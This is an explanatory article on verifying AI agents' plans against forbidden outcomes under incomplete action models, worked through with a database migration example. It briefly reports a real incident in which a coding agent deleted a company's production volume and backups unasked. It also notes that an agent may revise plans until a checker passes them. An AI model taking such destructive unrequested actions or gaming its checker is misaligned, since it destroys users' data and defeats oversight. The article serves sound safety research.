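# Checking an AI agent's plans against prohibited outcomes when the effects of its actions are only partly known

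## The problem, its terms and a worked example

Plan checking means deciding, before an AI agent acts, whether its proposed steps could cause a forbidden outcome. The agent may be a robot, or a language model with access to a company's servers. If the checker had a complete and correct description of what each action does, it would only need to work through the plan step by step. In practice the description has gaps. A deletion command may remove more than its name suggests, and a copying tool may leave things out without warning. A useful check has to cover effects that the description possibly omits as well as the known ones.

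Most of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs work out courses of action. A *state* describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the task requires. An *action* turns one state into another. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent proposes before taking any of them, and it may branch depending on what the agent observes along the way. An *action model* describes when the agent can take each action and what the action changes. A *world model* also covers the agent's surroundings, such as other programs or the people who use them. A *prohibited outcome* is a state or course of events that must not occur, or whose probability must not exceed a stated limit.

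When the action model has gaps, several complete models may fit what the checker knows. Each is a *candidate model*, and *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) calls the full collection the "completion set". Every independent yes-or-no question that the checker cannot answer doubles the number of candidates. A small example in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) has two doubtful preconditions (conditions that an action may need before it can run) and three doubtful effects, which gives 2^5 = 32 candidates.

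A check can then end in three ways. Let p(M) be the probability that the plan leads to the prohibited outcome if M is the true model, and let δ be the highest probability that the prohibition permits, which is zero for a flat ban. The plan is safe under every candidate model if the largest p(M) is at most δ. It is unsafe under every candidate model if the smallest p(M) exceeds δ. If p(M) exceeds δ under some candidate models but not others, the plan is *undecided*, because the available knowledge is not enough to determine whether it is safe.

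### A database migration

Consider a constructed example. An agent has the job of moving a company's records from an old storage volume, which is a kind of virtual disk, to a new server. It proposes this plan:

1. Take a snapshot of the old volume, that is, a frozen copy of its contents.
2. Copy the data to the new server.
3. Delete the old volume.

The prohibited outcome is that no intact copy of the records is left, where "intact" means that no record is missing. The checker does not know two things about the tools:

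- **Unknown A:** deleting a volume also removes its snapshots.
- **Unknown B:** the copying tool silently skips records that another program has locked.

Suppose also that some records are locked when the copy runs, that the snapshot captures all records, including locked ones, and that everything else works as expected. We can then describe a state by whether the old volume exists, whether the snapshot exists, and whether the new server holds a complete copy. At the start, only the volume exists. Step 1 adds the snapshot. Step 2 adds a complete copy unless B is true. Step 3 removes the volume, and also removes the snapshot if A is true. Since A and B can each be true or false, there are four candidate models, and the plan ends in a different state under each.

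| What is true | Snapshot | Copy on the new server | Intact copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | kept | complete | two |
| A only | removed | complete | one |
| B only | kept | incomplete | one |
| Both A and B | removed | incomplete | none |

Only A and B together cause the loss. A reviewer who considered only A would approve the plan because the new server makes up for the missing snapshot, and one who considered only B would approve it because the snapshot would serve as a backup. Each would be relying on the safeguard that the other had reason to doubt, so a check that considers unknowns one at a time misses this failure.

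The plan is undecided because it is harmless under three of the four candidate models but not the fourth. This does not mean the risk is one in four, since the table doesn't show how likely A and B are or whether they tend to occur together. If the agent stopped after step 2, the plan would be safe under all four models, because the old volume would still be there. If the agent carried out only step 3, it would destroy the records under all four. Adding a branch that halts the migration when the copying tool reports an error would leave the verdict undecided, because under B the tool skips records without reporting an error.

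Something like Unknown A occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Railway kept volume-level backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too. Railway had documented this behavior. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent's decision, because a single call could wipe everything without confirmation. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The incident is evidence of hidden effects, but it doesn't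 test plan checking, because nobody had asked for the deletion and there was no migration plan to review.

### What can be unknown

A and B both concern the effects of actions, but a checker may also be unsure of the starting state. In the migration, it might not know whether any records are locked or whether the old volume was intact. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, studied plans that must succeed whichever of the allowed states the world is in, without any sensing along the way. They called this conformant planning, in contrast to contingency planning, where the agent observes the world and then chooses a branch.

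The checker may also be unsure when an action is possible, and it can do harm to assume wrongly either that an action will work or that it can't be taken. If the snapshot needs more free space than the account has, step 1 fails, and an agent that continues anyway reaches step 3 without a safeguard the plan assumed. The opposite error occurred in the PocketOS case. Crane had created an access token for managing web domains and, by his account, didn't know that it could also be used to delete volumes, so the agent could take an action he would have thought impossible.

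According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, most methods for planning with incomplete models count a plan as valid if it works under the most optimistic reading of the model. They assume that doubtful preconditions do not apply, that doubtful additions to the state happen, and that doubtful removals do not. This is reasonable for a planner looking for a plan that might work. In the migration example, however, a planner using this convention would assume that the copy is complete and the snapshot survives, and so would accept the plan. A safety check must also consider the unfavourable readings.

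Even a checker with a full list of possible effects may lack their probabilities. A network fault might interrupt one copy in a thousand or one in fifty, and if a prohibition sets a numerical limit, the plan could meet it at the first rate and break it at the second.

The hardest gap to handle is a feature that the model lacks altogether. Suppose the snapshot is encrypted and the only key is on the old volume. Deleting the volume then makes the snapshot useless even if A is false. None of the four candidate models represents a key, so the true model is not among them, and a verdict of "safe under every candidate" could be wrong. A good prediction record is only limited evidence of safety, since a model can correctly predict the results of many copies and snapshots in which the key never matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that predictive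 accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors elsewhere, including in observations, memory or execution, can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from *chance*, which is randomness in the world itself (aleatoric uncertainty), or from *ignorance*, which is not knowing which candidate model is true (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or can put it at 20 per cent while having too little data to trust the figure. More information could improve the 20 per cent estimate, but it would not make the rain in the first case any less random.

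In the migration, A is a matter of ignorance. The platform either removes snapshots along with the volume or does not, and reading the documentation or running a trial on an empty volume could settle the question before any records are at risk. A network fault during the copy is a matter of chance, but the checker may also not know how often such faults occur. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes this combination as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty, which sampling the system can reduce.

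*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) treats the distinction between randomness and missing knowledge as dependent on the modelling context. For example, whether a record is locked at two in the morning looks random to someone who knows only the average rate of locking, but quite predictable to someone who has the timetable of the program that locks it.

The distinction between chance and ignorance matters to a checker because it can usually hold a plan back while someone finds out more, which helps only against ignorance. The distinction may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide now, since it has to act on its overall probability of harm. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* attributes this argument to Bayesians, who use probability for both kinds of uncertainty, and it has force for a single decision that nobody can postpone.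 The distinction also matters when an action is repeated. If each of a hundred migrations independently has a one per cent chance of loss, one will fail on average. If instead there is a one per cent probability that the platform has a hidden defect that ruins every migration, the expected number of failures is the same, but either all hundred succeed or all hundred fail. A regulator or an insurer would have good reason to treat these cases differently.

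### Sound and complete checks

A check is *sound* if it never passes a plan that can lead to a prohibited outcome, provided its stated assumptions hold. If the prohibition sets a probability limit, a sound check must never pass a plan whose risk exceeds that limit. A check is *complete* if it passes every plan that is in fact safe. Either property is easy to get without the other, because a check that refuses every plan is sound and one that passes every plan is complete.

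A checker that lacks relevant facts about an action's effects cannot always be both sound and complete. Suppose two companies have platforms that look identical to the checker, but both A and B are true at the first and only A is true at the second. The migration plan destroys the records at the first company and is harmless at the second. Since the checker has the same information in both cases, it must give the same answer. It is unsound if it passes the plan and incomplete if it refuses it. More computing power does not help, because the checker lacks a fact about the copying tool. People who build checks for prohibited outcomes generally give up completeness, so their checks refuse some safe plans.

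Under the proviso about assumptions, a check that assumes deletion never touches snapshots would pass the migration and still be sound, since its guarantee applies only where that assumption is true. The guarantee would be correct but worthless to a company on a platform where A and B both hold.

### From Winslett's robot to Guaranteed Safe AI

Winslett (1987) posed the question in this form almost forty years ago, in *Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information*. She imagined a robot called Robbie that already has a plan for reaching a goal, and asked whether Robbie can use it without passing through any of a set of forbidden states. Her everyday example was whether one can get to the airport in time without speeding. A "generalized" plan is one that the robot can reuse. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson had already shown, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*,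 how STRIPS, an early robot problem-solver, could replace the particular objects in a finished plan with parameters, so that the same plan would work for other objects. Reuse creates the difficulty because whoever made the plan may not have had today's prohibitions in mind, much as a standard migration script may predate a company's rules about its records.

Winslett compared two ways of testing the plan: adding the new constraints to the preconditions of every action, or proving that they hold in every world that could arise during execution. The proof would have to work from any starting state consistent with what Robbie knows. *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) addresses the difficulty in the migration, where the descriptions of the actions themselves are incomplete.

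*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a broad modern statement of the problem. This position paper proposes a family of methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each method has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and supplies a proof or numerical bound that others can audit. The guarantee does not require anyone to understand how the AI system arrived at its output, so an opaque agent could propose the migration and the verifier would need only the plan.

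The world model makes it possible to check a plan's outcomes. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can only confirm relations between the system's inputs and its outputs. It could confirm that the agent's plan puts the copy before the deletion, but not that any records survive.

Their formal definition puts chance and ignorance into one expression. A world model is a function

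m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) stands for all probability distributions over what the agent observes next and which state the world is in next, and P(…) for sets of such distributions. For each state and action, then, the model returns a set of distributions. Chance is inside each distribution, and ignorance is the fact that the set may have several members. For step 3 of the migration the set has two: in one the volume disappears and the snapshot certainly stays, and in the other both certainly disappear. The specification assigns each combination of policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions, of which a plan is a simple case) and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

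Returning a set avoids inventing a probability for A. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the candidates can be given probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. They suggest using sets for human behaviour in particular, because an accurate and readable model of it may not be achievable. The world model can list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every one. In the migration, if an employee might add records to the old volume while the copy runs, the model would list both possibilities.

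They also ask that the model include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is an *over-approximation*. The set-valued function above easily produces one. If a plan deleted two volumes, the function would allow the first deletion to remove its volume's snapshots and the second to leave its snapshots in place, unless the state also recorded how the platform behaves. A real platform would presumably treat both deletions alike. The extra possibilities do not affect soundness, because a plan that is safe in the larger model is also safe in reality. But they add false alarms, since the verifier may reject a plan because of a sequence of events that could never happen.

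Researchers disagree about how to obtain such a model for anything as untidy as a company's servers, let alone the wider world. Engineers can write some models by hand, but others will have to be learned from data, and a learned model may be too opaque for a verifier to work with. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore calls for agents that, as they learn, build both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. The paper proposes a research programme, but supports it partly with existing work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error.

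## Stating the prohibited outcomes

A verifier can check a plan against a prohibition only if the prohibition is written in a form the verifier can evaluate. "Don't lose the records" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or what makes a copy intact. A prohibition can ban certain states, restrict the order of events, cap the probability of an outcome, or allow for uncertainty about what counts as harm.

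### Four forms of prohibition

The simplest form is a set of forbidden states. In the migration, let V mean that the old volume exists, S that the snapshot exists, and C that the new server holds a complete copy. These three facts give eight possible states, and the prohibition rules out one of them:

F = {s : V, S and C are all false in s}.

The plan must stay out of F, the set of forbidden states, at every step. Checking only the final state is enough here, because no later step can bring the records back once the last copy is gone. That check would not be enough for a ban on exposing the records to the public, because an agent could open access while copying them and close it afterwards. A set of forbidden states works for any harm that an observer could recognise from the state of the world at one moment.

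Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of work on specifying and checking the plans of language-model agents, give the example that authentication must come before data access. The state after the access may look the same whether or not anyone logged in. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, can express such a rule. One for the migration is

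¬delete W compared.

Here *delete* is true when the agent deletes the old volume, and *compared* is true once a record-by-record comparison has found everything on the new server. The sign ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until". The formula means that the agent does not delete the old volume until a comparison has found every record on the new server, and if that never happens, it never deletes the volume.

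The original plan contains no comparison, so it breaks this rule under all four candidate models, and the checker can tell this by reading the plan. The order rule therefore decides a case that the ban on F leaves undecided, but it also rules out the plan on platforms where it would do no harm. A plan can also satisfy the order rule and still cause F, because an employee could add a record to the old volume after the comparison, and the deletion would then destroy the only copy. An order rule is most useful when the checker can see what the agent does but can't reliably tell what its actions cause.

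If chance makes a flat ban impossible to meet, the prohibition can set a ceiling on probability:

Pr(the run enters F) ≤ 0.001.

In the example, where no candidate model involves chance, this gives the same verdicts as the flat ban. Suppose instead that a network fault silently spoils one copy in a hundred. The snapshot still saves the records if A is false, but if only A is true, the risk of losing them is now 0.01. A ceiling of 0.001 makes the plan unsafe under two candidate models, while a ceiling of 0.02 makes it unsafe only if both A and B are true.

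A ceiling also needs a scope. If a company runs a thousand independent migrations, each with a risk of exactly 0.001 of losing its records, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which limit how often per year harmful events of a given size may occur. They argue that collective deliberation would ideally determine such criteria.

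Sometimes the people writing the prohibition can't say exactly what they want to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "harm" as a vague predicate, since people disagree in some cases about whether anyone has been harmed. They allow a verifier to use several specifications or a probability distribution over them. Suppose the copying tool drops each record's creation date, and the company's lawyers are unsure whether an undated record is "intact". If it is, only A and B together cause a loss. If it isn't, the new server never holds an intact copy, so A alone causes a loss. The checker can make harm a variable that depends on the reading of "intact" as well as on the state, and then either require the plan to pass on both readings or give each a probability. Some Bayesian risk bounds likewise treat harm as a random variable. Someone with the authority to do so still has to decide what "intact"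 means, because testing the platform could only establish whether A is true.

### Prohibitions that override the goal

When a prohibition conflicts with the agent's task, the agent needs to know which takes priority. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of constraint, one that overrides the agent's goals and one that gives way to them.

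A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides the goal. If the agent can complete its task only by breaking the constraint, it must refuse the task. Let W₀ be the starting state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every way of filling in the variables in C,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

For the disk, C could be "file f is on tape or f still exists", which must stay true of every file. For the migration, the condition could be "V or S or C", using the letters defined earlier. Keeping this condition true is equivalent to banning F, because the old volume exists at the start.

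Because the constraint refers to W₀, the agent must not create new violations but need not repair old ones. If the constraint is to keep files private and one file is already public, the agent may leave it public. The reference to W₀ also ensures that no set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, since an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

Weld and Etzioni built the test into the planner. Before adding an action, the planner works out whether any of its effects could break a constraint, and under what condition. If there is a danger, it has four options:

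- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action makes nothing worse.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- **Evade:** the planner makes another part of the constraint true, so that the constraint still holds after the action.
- **Refuse:** the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way.

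When the planner considers deleting a paper that has no backup, it can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It must either evade the effect by archiving the file first or give up the deletion. In the migration, evasion would mean making sure that the copy is complete before step 3.

A *restore* constraint has to hold only when the plan ends, and doesn't apply where the goal conflicts with it. For example, an agent that uncompresses files to search them should compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan that satisfies the dont-disturb constraints, then adds clean-up goals, abandoning any that it can't achieve. The agent can therefore leave changes in place that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni argued that this method often works because most actions in settings such as software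 can be reversed. A restore constraint is wrong for the migration because no clean-up can recreate lost records.

Weld and Etzioni's method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions are indivisible, with deterministic and fully predictable effects. The method also requires each action's description to list everything the action changes. Unknowns A and B both violate these assumptions. If the description of deletion doesn't mention snapshots, the planner will treat the snapshot as unaffected, find no threat to the constraint and accept the plan. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important question they left open was how to weaken these assumptions.

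### Side effects that nobody mentioned

A planner with an accurate model can still cause harm that nobody thought to prohibit. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal did not explicitly call for. Side effects may be harmless, like a new entry in a server log, or serious, like the loss of a snapshot.

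When engineers write a planning model by hand, they usually develop the goal along with it, which forces them to think about what the actions change. When the model is learned from data, the goal is written separately. The person who sets it may not know all the facts the model can represent, and so may leave out part of what they want. They may misread a term, such as how small an object must be to count as "small" in the model. They may trust a model that wrongly rules out a side effect. Or they may expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as a colleague would. For example, someone who asks for the records to be on the new server may assume they don't need to add "and keep the backups".

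Learned models may also reduce the problem, because a planner whose model represents many features of the world can detect changes that the user never mentioned. Klassen and colleagues describe algorithms from their earlier work that minimise the number of facts a plan changes, or the number of goals it prevents others from achieving. In one test problem, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal concerns only the factory, but a planner that considers the animals' goals will have it clean up some of the oil.

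In the migration, if the goal were only to have the records on the new server, a planner that minimises changes would copy the data and stop. That plan is safe under all four candidate models. If the goal also included removing the old volume, the deletion would no longer count as a side effect, and the planner would need a correct description of what else the deletion removes.

The planner can also ask the user which features it may safely change, or offer several different plans and let the user choose. A user who knows that deletion removes snapshots could reject the migration plan even if the model can't represent snapshots. This takes human effort, and it works only if the user knows about the effect. The automatic methods need an accurate model with the right vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues tested theirs on hand-made problems that already included the relevant facts, so the tests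 don't show that a learned model would contain them. They recommend that model-learning methods capture more of an action's effects than the current task requires.

### Missing terms and misleading measures

No algorithm can directly protect something that the model has no term for. The key to the encrypted snapshot is on the old volume, but nobody can write "keep the key" as a formula if the model can't represent keys. A ban on all deletions would protect the key without naming it, but would also rule out every migration that ends by removing the old volume. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions "conservative", meaning that they are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

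Ideally, whoever turns a request into a formula would point out any missing terms. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they translate goals into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems. The researchers, who work at Filuta AI, collected 90 goals in ordinary English from colleagues, more than half of them from people with no PDDL experience. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given planning models. The researchers prompted the language models to say when a goal was too ambiguous or necessary terms were missing.

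Six language models released in 2025, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave correct answers for 92 to 96 per cent of the goals. For the 45 inexpressible goals, each model still produced two to four formulas when it should have produced none. In a safety check, this is the worse kind of error, because the user has no warning that the intended prohibition is missing. An earlier prompt, without examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, had led to many more such errors. The scoring was lenient in that any statement that a goal was inexpressible counted as correct, even if the explanation was wrong. The test also used goals for video-game testing rather than prohibitions.

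If the model has no term for a prohibited outcome, its designers may substitute something measurable. Suppose the model tracks how many records each machine holds but not what is in them. A checker could then treat equal counts as a sign that the copy is complete, but the counts would also match if a copying tool wrote an empty placeholder for each locked record. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy may track harm well in normal conditions and fail once a capable system optimises for it. An agent that keeps revising its plan until the checker accepts it is optimising for the proxy, even if it has no tendency to deceive.

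Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reason to keep optimising. This removes some of the optimisation pressure, but a bad plan can still satisfy a bad proxy. Learning what people want from data about their choices is not a general solution either, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot identify a single underlying reward function (a numerical description of a person's preferences).

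### From ordinary language to logic

Translation can also go wrong when the model has all the necessary terms. Suppose a translator turns "keep an intact copy" into "V or S or the copying tool has finished without an error". The formula is grammatical and looks reasonable. But under B the tool reports no error, so the checker, with no mistake in its logic, passes the migration plan under all four candidate models, including the one in which the plan destroys the records.

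Dantas and colleagues report figures from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL were semantically correct. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL files in three simple settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, as in "all blocks are in a single tower". Each model received a description and the available actions, and had to write out the objects, the starting state and the goal.

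Many different PDDL files can describe the same problem, so a word-for-word comparison would reject correct answers. Zuo and colleagues instead converted each file into a graph, added facts that the goal implied but did not list, and looked for a one-to-one matching between the objects in the two files. They tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and also trained the Gemma models on examples of the task. A program could parse 96.1 per cent of the files that GPT-4o produced without such training, and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent matched the intended problem. The best result in the study was 34.2 per cent, from the largest Gemma 2 model after training. These two percentages come from different models under different conditions, so they are not a range for language models in general.

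These results are also a poor estimate of how often a translated prohibition would be wrong. Zuo and colleagues tested starting states and goals, not prohibitions. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the settings did not use, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake. It breaks the given format but may not change what the user asked for. The models are also from 2024. Balyo and colleagues found much higher scores, but these don't measure the improvement since then, because their models had to write only the goal, and half of the correct answers were refusals.

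Newer models can still produce translations that are usable but not faithful. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model up to three attempts at each translation. To be accepted, a translation had to parse, fit the given actions, lead to a valid plan and pass a review by a language model. Acceptance could still differ substantially from agreement with the reference file. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on problems with time or numerical quantities. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the comparison available for every problem was structural, and files with different structures can be equivalent.

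A mistranslated prohibition is harder to notice than a mistranslated goal, because an agent with the wrong goal usually does something visibly different from what the user wanted, while an agent with the wrong prohibition may show no sign of the error until the harm occurs. Dantas and colleagues identify two methods as current best practice: asking the user about ambiguous requirements, and breaking complex requirements into simpler parts before translating them. Both reduce errors, but neither guarantees that the formula matches what the user meant.

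### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the migration.

| Level | What it demands | Possible version for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specification | The agent acts without one |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety | Reviewers read the plan |
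| 2 | A specification in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A language model applies "don't lose the records" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The ban on entering F |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | The same ban, with a trained classifier deciding whether a copy is intact |
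| 5 | A specification built from parts that AI writes and humans audit in full | AI drafts a rule for each storage tool and engineers check every rule |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, which take substantial effort | Rules for every serious harm an agent could do on the company's servers |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The ban on F would be a tiny part of it |

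The condition "if it succeeded" matters because a sound rule at level 3 is more useful than a failed attempt at level 6. Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding. This is much harder in open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids this problem, but the verifier then needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

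Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by generating cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. One version of the migration rule requires a complete copy, and the other requires only that the copying tool finish without an error. They give different verdicts in the case where A and B are both true. A manager who can't read either formula could look at the result, a new server with records missing and no backup, and say which verdict is right.

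## Writing down what is unknown about the actions

A formula such as "V or S or C" is only as useful as the action model the checker tests it against. Planning models usually describe an action with three lists: its preconditions, the facts it makes true (add effects) and the facts it makes false (delete effects). For deleting the old volume, V is both a precondition and a delete effect. The snapshot is in none of the lists, either because deletion leaves it intact or because deletion affects it and nobody has found out. Researchers have several notations for marking such gaps, which differ in how much the user has to claim.

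### Possible preconditions and effects

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* gives each action three further lists: facts it might need, facts it might make true and facts it might make false. Unknown A becomes a possible delete effect, because deleting the volume might make S false. Unknown B becomes a possible add effect, because the copying tool might or might not make C true while some records are locked. With k such entries there are 2^k candidate models, so these two give four, which are the rows of the migration table.

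The entries represent what is unknown about the actions, rather than randomness in their effects. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls. If the fault exists, every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail, so trying again is pointless, whereas a second attempt would help if the gripper had slipped at random. Similarly, under B, running the copying tool again won't help if the same records are still locked.

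The modeller also has to choose how much each entry covers. Suppose the company has ten volumes. A single entry for the general delete action means that the platform treats all ten alike, which leaves two possibilities for A. Ten separate entries leave 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, and in nearly all of them the platform removes some volumes' snapshots and keeps others'. Between these two options, the modeller can state that the effect depends on, for example, the type of storage, so that volumes of the same type behave alike.

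The modeler must also choose what happens when an action's preconditions are false. The paper assumes that the action changes nothing and the plan continues, while in standard planning models the whole plan fails. If step 1 of the migration fails for lack of space, a standard model ends the plan before the deletion, which is accurate only if the real agent also stops there.

A list of possible effects covers only the doubts that someone thought to write down. In Garland and Lesh's notation, by contrast, an action may have any precondition or effect that its description omits, unless the modeller states that the action does not rely on a fact, does not make it true or does not make it false. Unless the modeller states that deletion does not change S, the snapshot counts as at risk, even if nobody has thought of A. Garland and Lesh assume that the effects already in the description are correct,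 so B has to be written as an omitted precondition, namely that the copying tool makes C true only if no record is locked.

This covers more surprises, but the modeller must write many statements before any plan looks safe, and shortcuts can be dangerous. Garland and Lesh's program has an option to assume that an action never destroys its own preconditions unless its description says so. If a careful engineer added "a snapshot exists" to the preconditions of deletion, the program with this option on would assume that deletion preserves the snapshot, which amounts to assuming that A is false.

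### Sets, intervals and prior weights

A modeller can list the possible results of each action, without probabilities, instead of listing candidate models. After step 2 the copy is complete or incomplete, and after step 3 the snapshot is there or gone. This assumes only that the list leaves nothing out. For a single migration, it gives the same verdict as the four candidate models. When actions are repeated, it allows more sequences of results than those models do, because an action's result can differ each time.

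Probability intervals give a lower and an upper limit for the chance of each result. They suit a network fault that spoils between one copy in a thousand and one in fifty. They suit A less well because A is a matter of ignorance, and an engineer with no evidence can only write "between 0 and 1", which is no more informative than the plain list. A narrower interval, such as 0 to 0.2, needs evidence, perhaps from a survey of similar platforms. If B has the same interval and is independent of A, the chance of losing the records is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If A and B may be dependent, it could be as high as 0.2. An interval Markov decision process is a model of states and actions that uses such intervals, and a later section explains how to compute with one.

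The most detailed option is a prior, which gives every candidate model a probability. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* attaches a weight to each possible precondition or effect, uses ½ where the modeller has no opinion, and multiplies the weights. For the migration, the risk of loss comes out at one in four only because of these default weights. In the paper's own example, a plan with three unknowns succeeds under six of eight candidate models, so its probability of success is 0.75 with default weights. Raising the weight of one doubtful precondition from ½ to 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.55.

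Multiplying the weights also assumes that the unknowns are independent. If flaws A and B each have a probability of 0.1, multiplying gives a 0.01 probability of loss. But if both flaws come from the same vendor and always occur together, the probability is 0.1, and if they never occur together, it is zero. Data can later update the prior, but only over the candidate models that the user included.

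| Notation | Unknowns A and B | What the user commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effects | Deletion may remove S, and copying may fail to add C | One combination is true and stays true |
| Set of allowed results | After step 2, C or not C; after step 3, S or not S | The list leaves out nothing that can happen |
| Probability intervals | Each flaw has a probability between 0 and 0.2 | The true probabilities lie within the limits |
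| Prior | 0.81 for neither, 0.09 for A only, 0.09 for B only, 0.01 for both | Every weight, and here also independence |

### Why a model should allow too much

For a given plan, let R be the set of runs the real system can produce, M the set of runs the model allows, and H the set of runs that contain the prohibited outcome. The model is an over-approximation if R ⊆ M, meaning that it allows every run the real system can produce. In that case, if the check finds that M and H have no run in common, then neither do R and H, so the plan can't lead to the prohibited outcome in the real system.

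On a platform where A is true and B is false, the real migration ends with one intact copy, on the new server. The model with all four combinations includes that run and three others. One of those three loses the records, so the check raises a false alarm. For the plan that stops after step 2, every run in the model leaves the old volume in place. The real run is one of them, so the records are safe.

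An under-approximation leaves out some real runs, so a clean result is little evidence that the plan is safe. Suppose A and B are both true, and an engineer builds a model from ten trial migrations that ran on quiet nights, when no record was locked, and all produced a complete copy. The model contains only runs like these, so the check passes the plan, but the first migration with a locked record destroys data. An under-approximation is still useful for finding faults, because any harmful run it contains can really happen.

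*Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction to analysing programs through simplified models of their behaviour, warns that some methods examine only the beginnings of runs and so can miss errors. A check that stopped after two steps would find nothing wrong with the migration. Over-approximation is needed even when the program is fully known. The lecture slides *Abstract interpretation* point out that no algorithm can compute the exact set of runs for every program, so an automatic safety proof has to work with a larger set.

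The argument applies to claims that something never happens, but not to claims that something *can* happen, such as "the company can restore the records from the snapshot". The larger model may contain a successful restore that the real platform doesn't allow.

### Sound abstraction and levels of world model

A real storage system has a state for every arrangement of data on its disks, while the migration model has eight states. Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified model a *sound abstraction* if, whenever the real system can step from one state to another, the model can step from its description of the first state to its description of the second. Their formal definition also covers steps with random results.

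Suppose A and B are true and the agent has finished step 2, so that V and S are true and C is false. The real deletion leaves all three false. A model in which deletion never affects snapshots fails the comparison because it requires S to stay true. If the model instead allows S to be either true or false after the deletion, it passes the comparison for this step.

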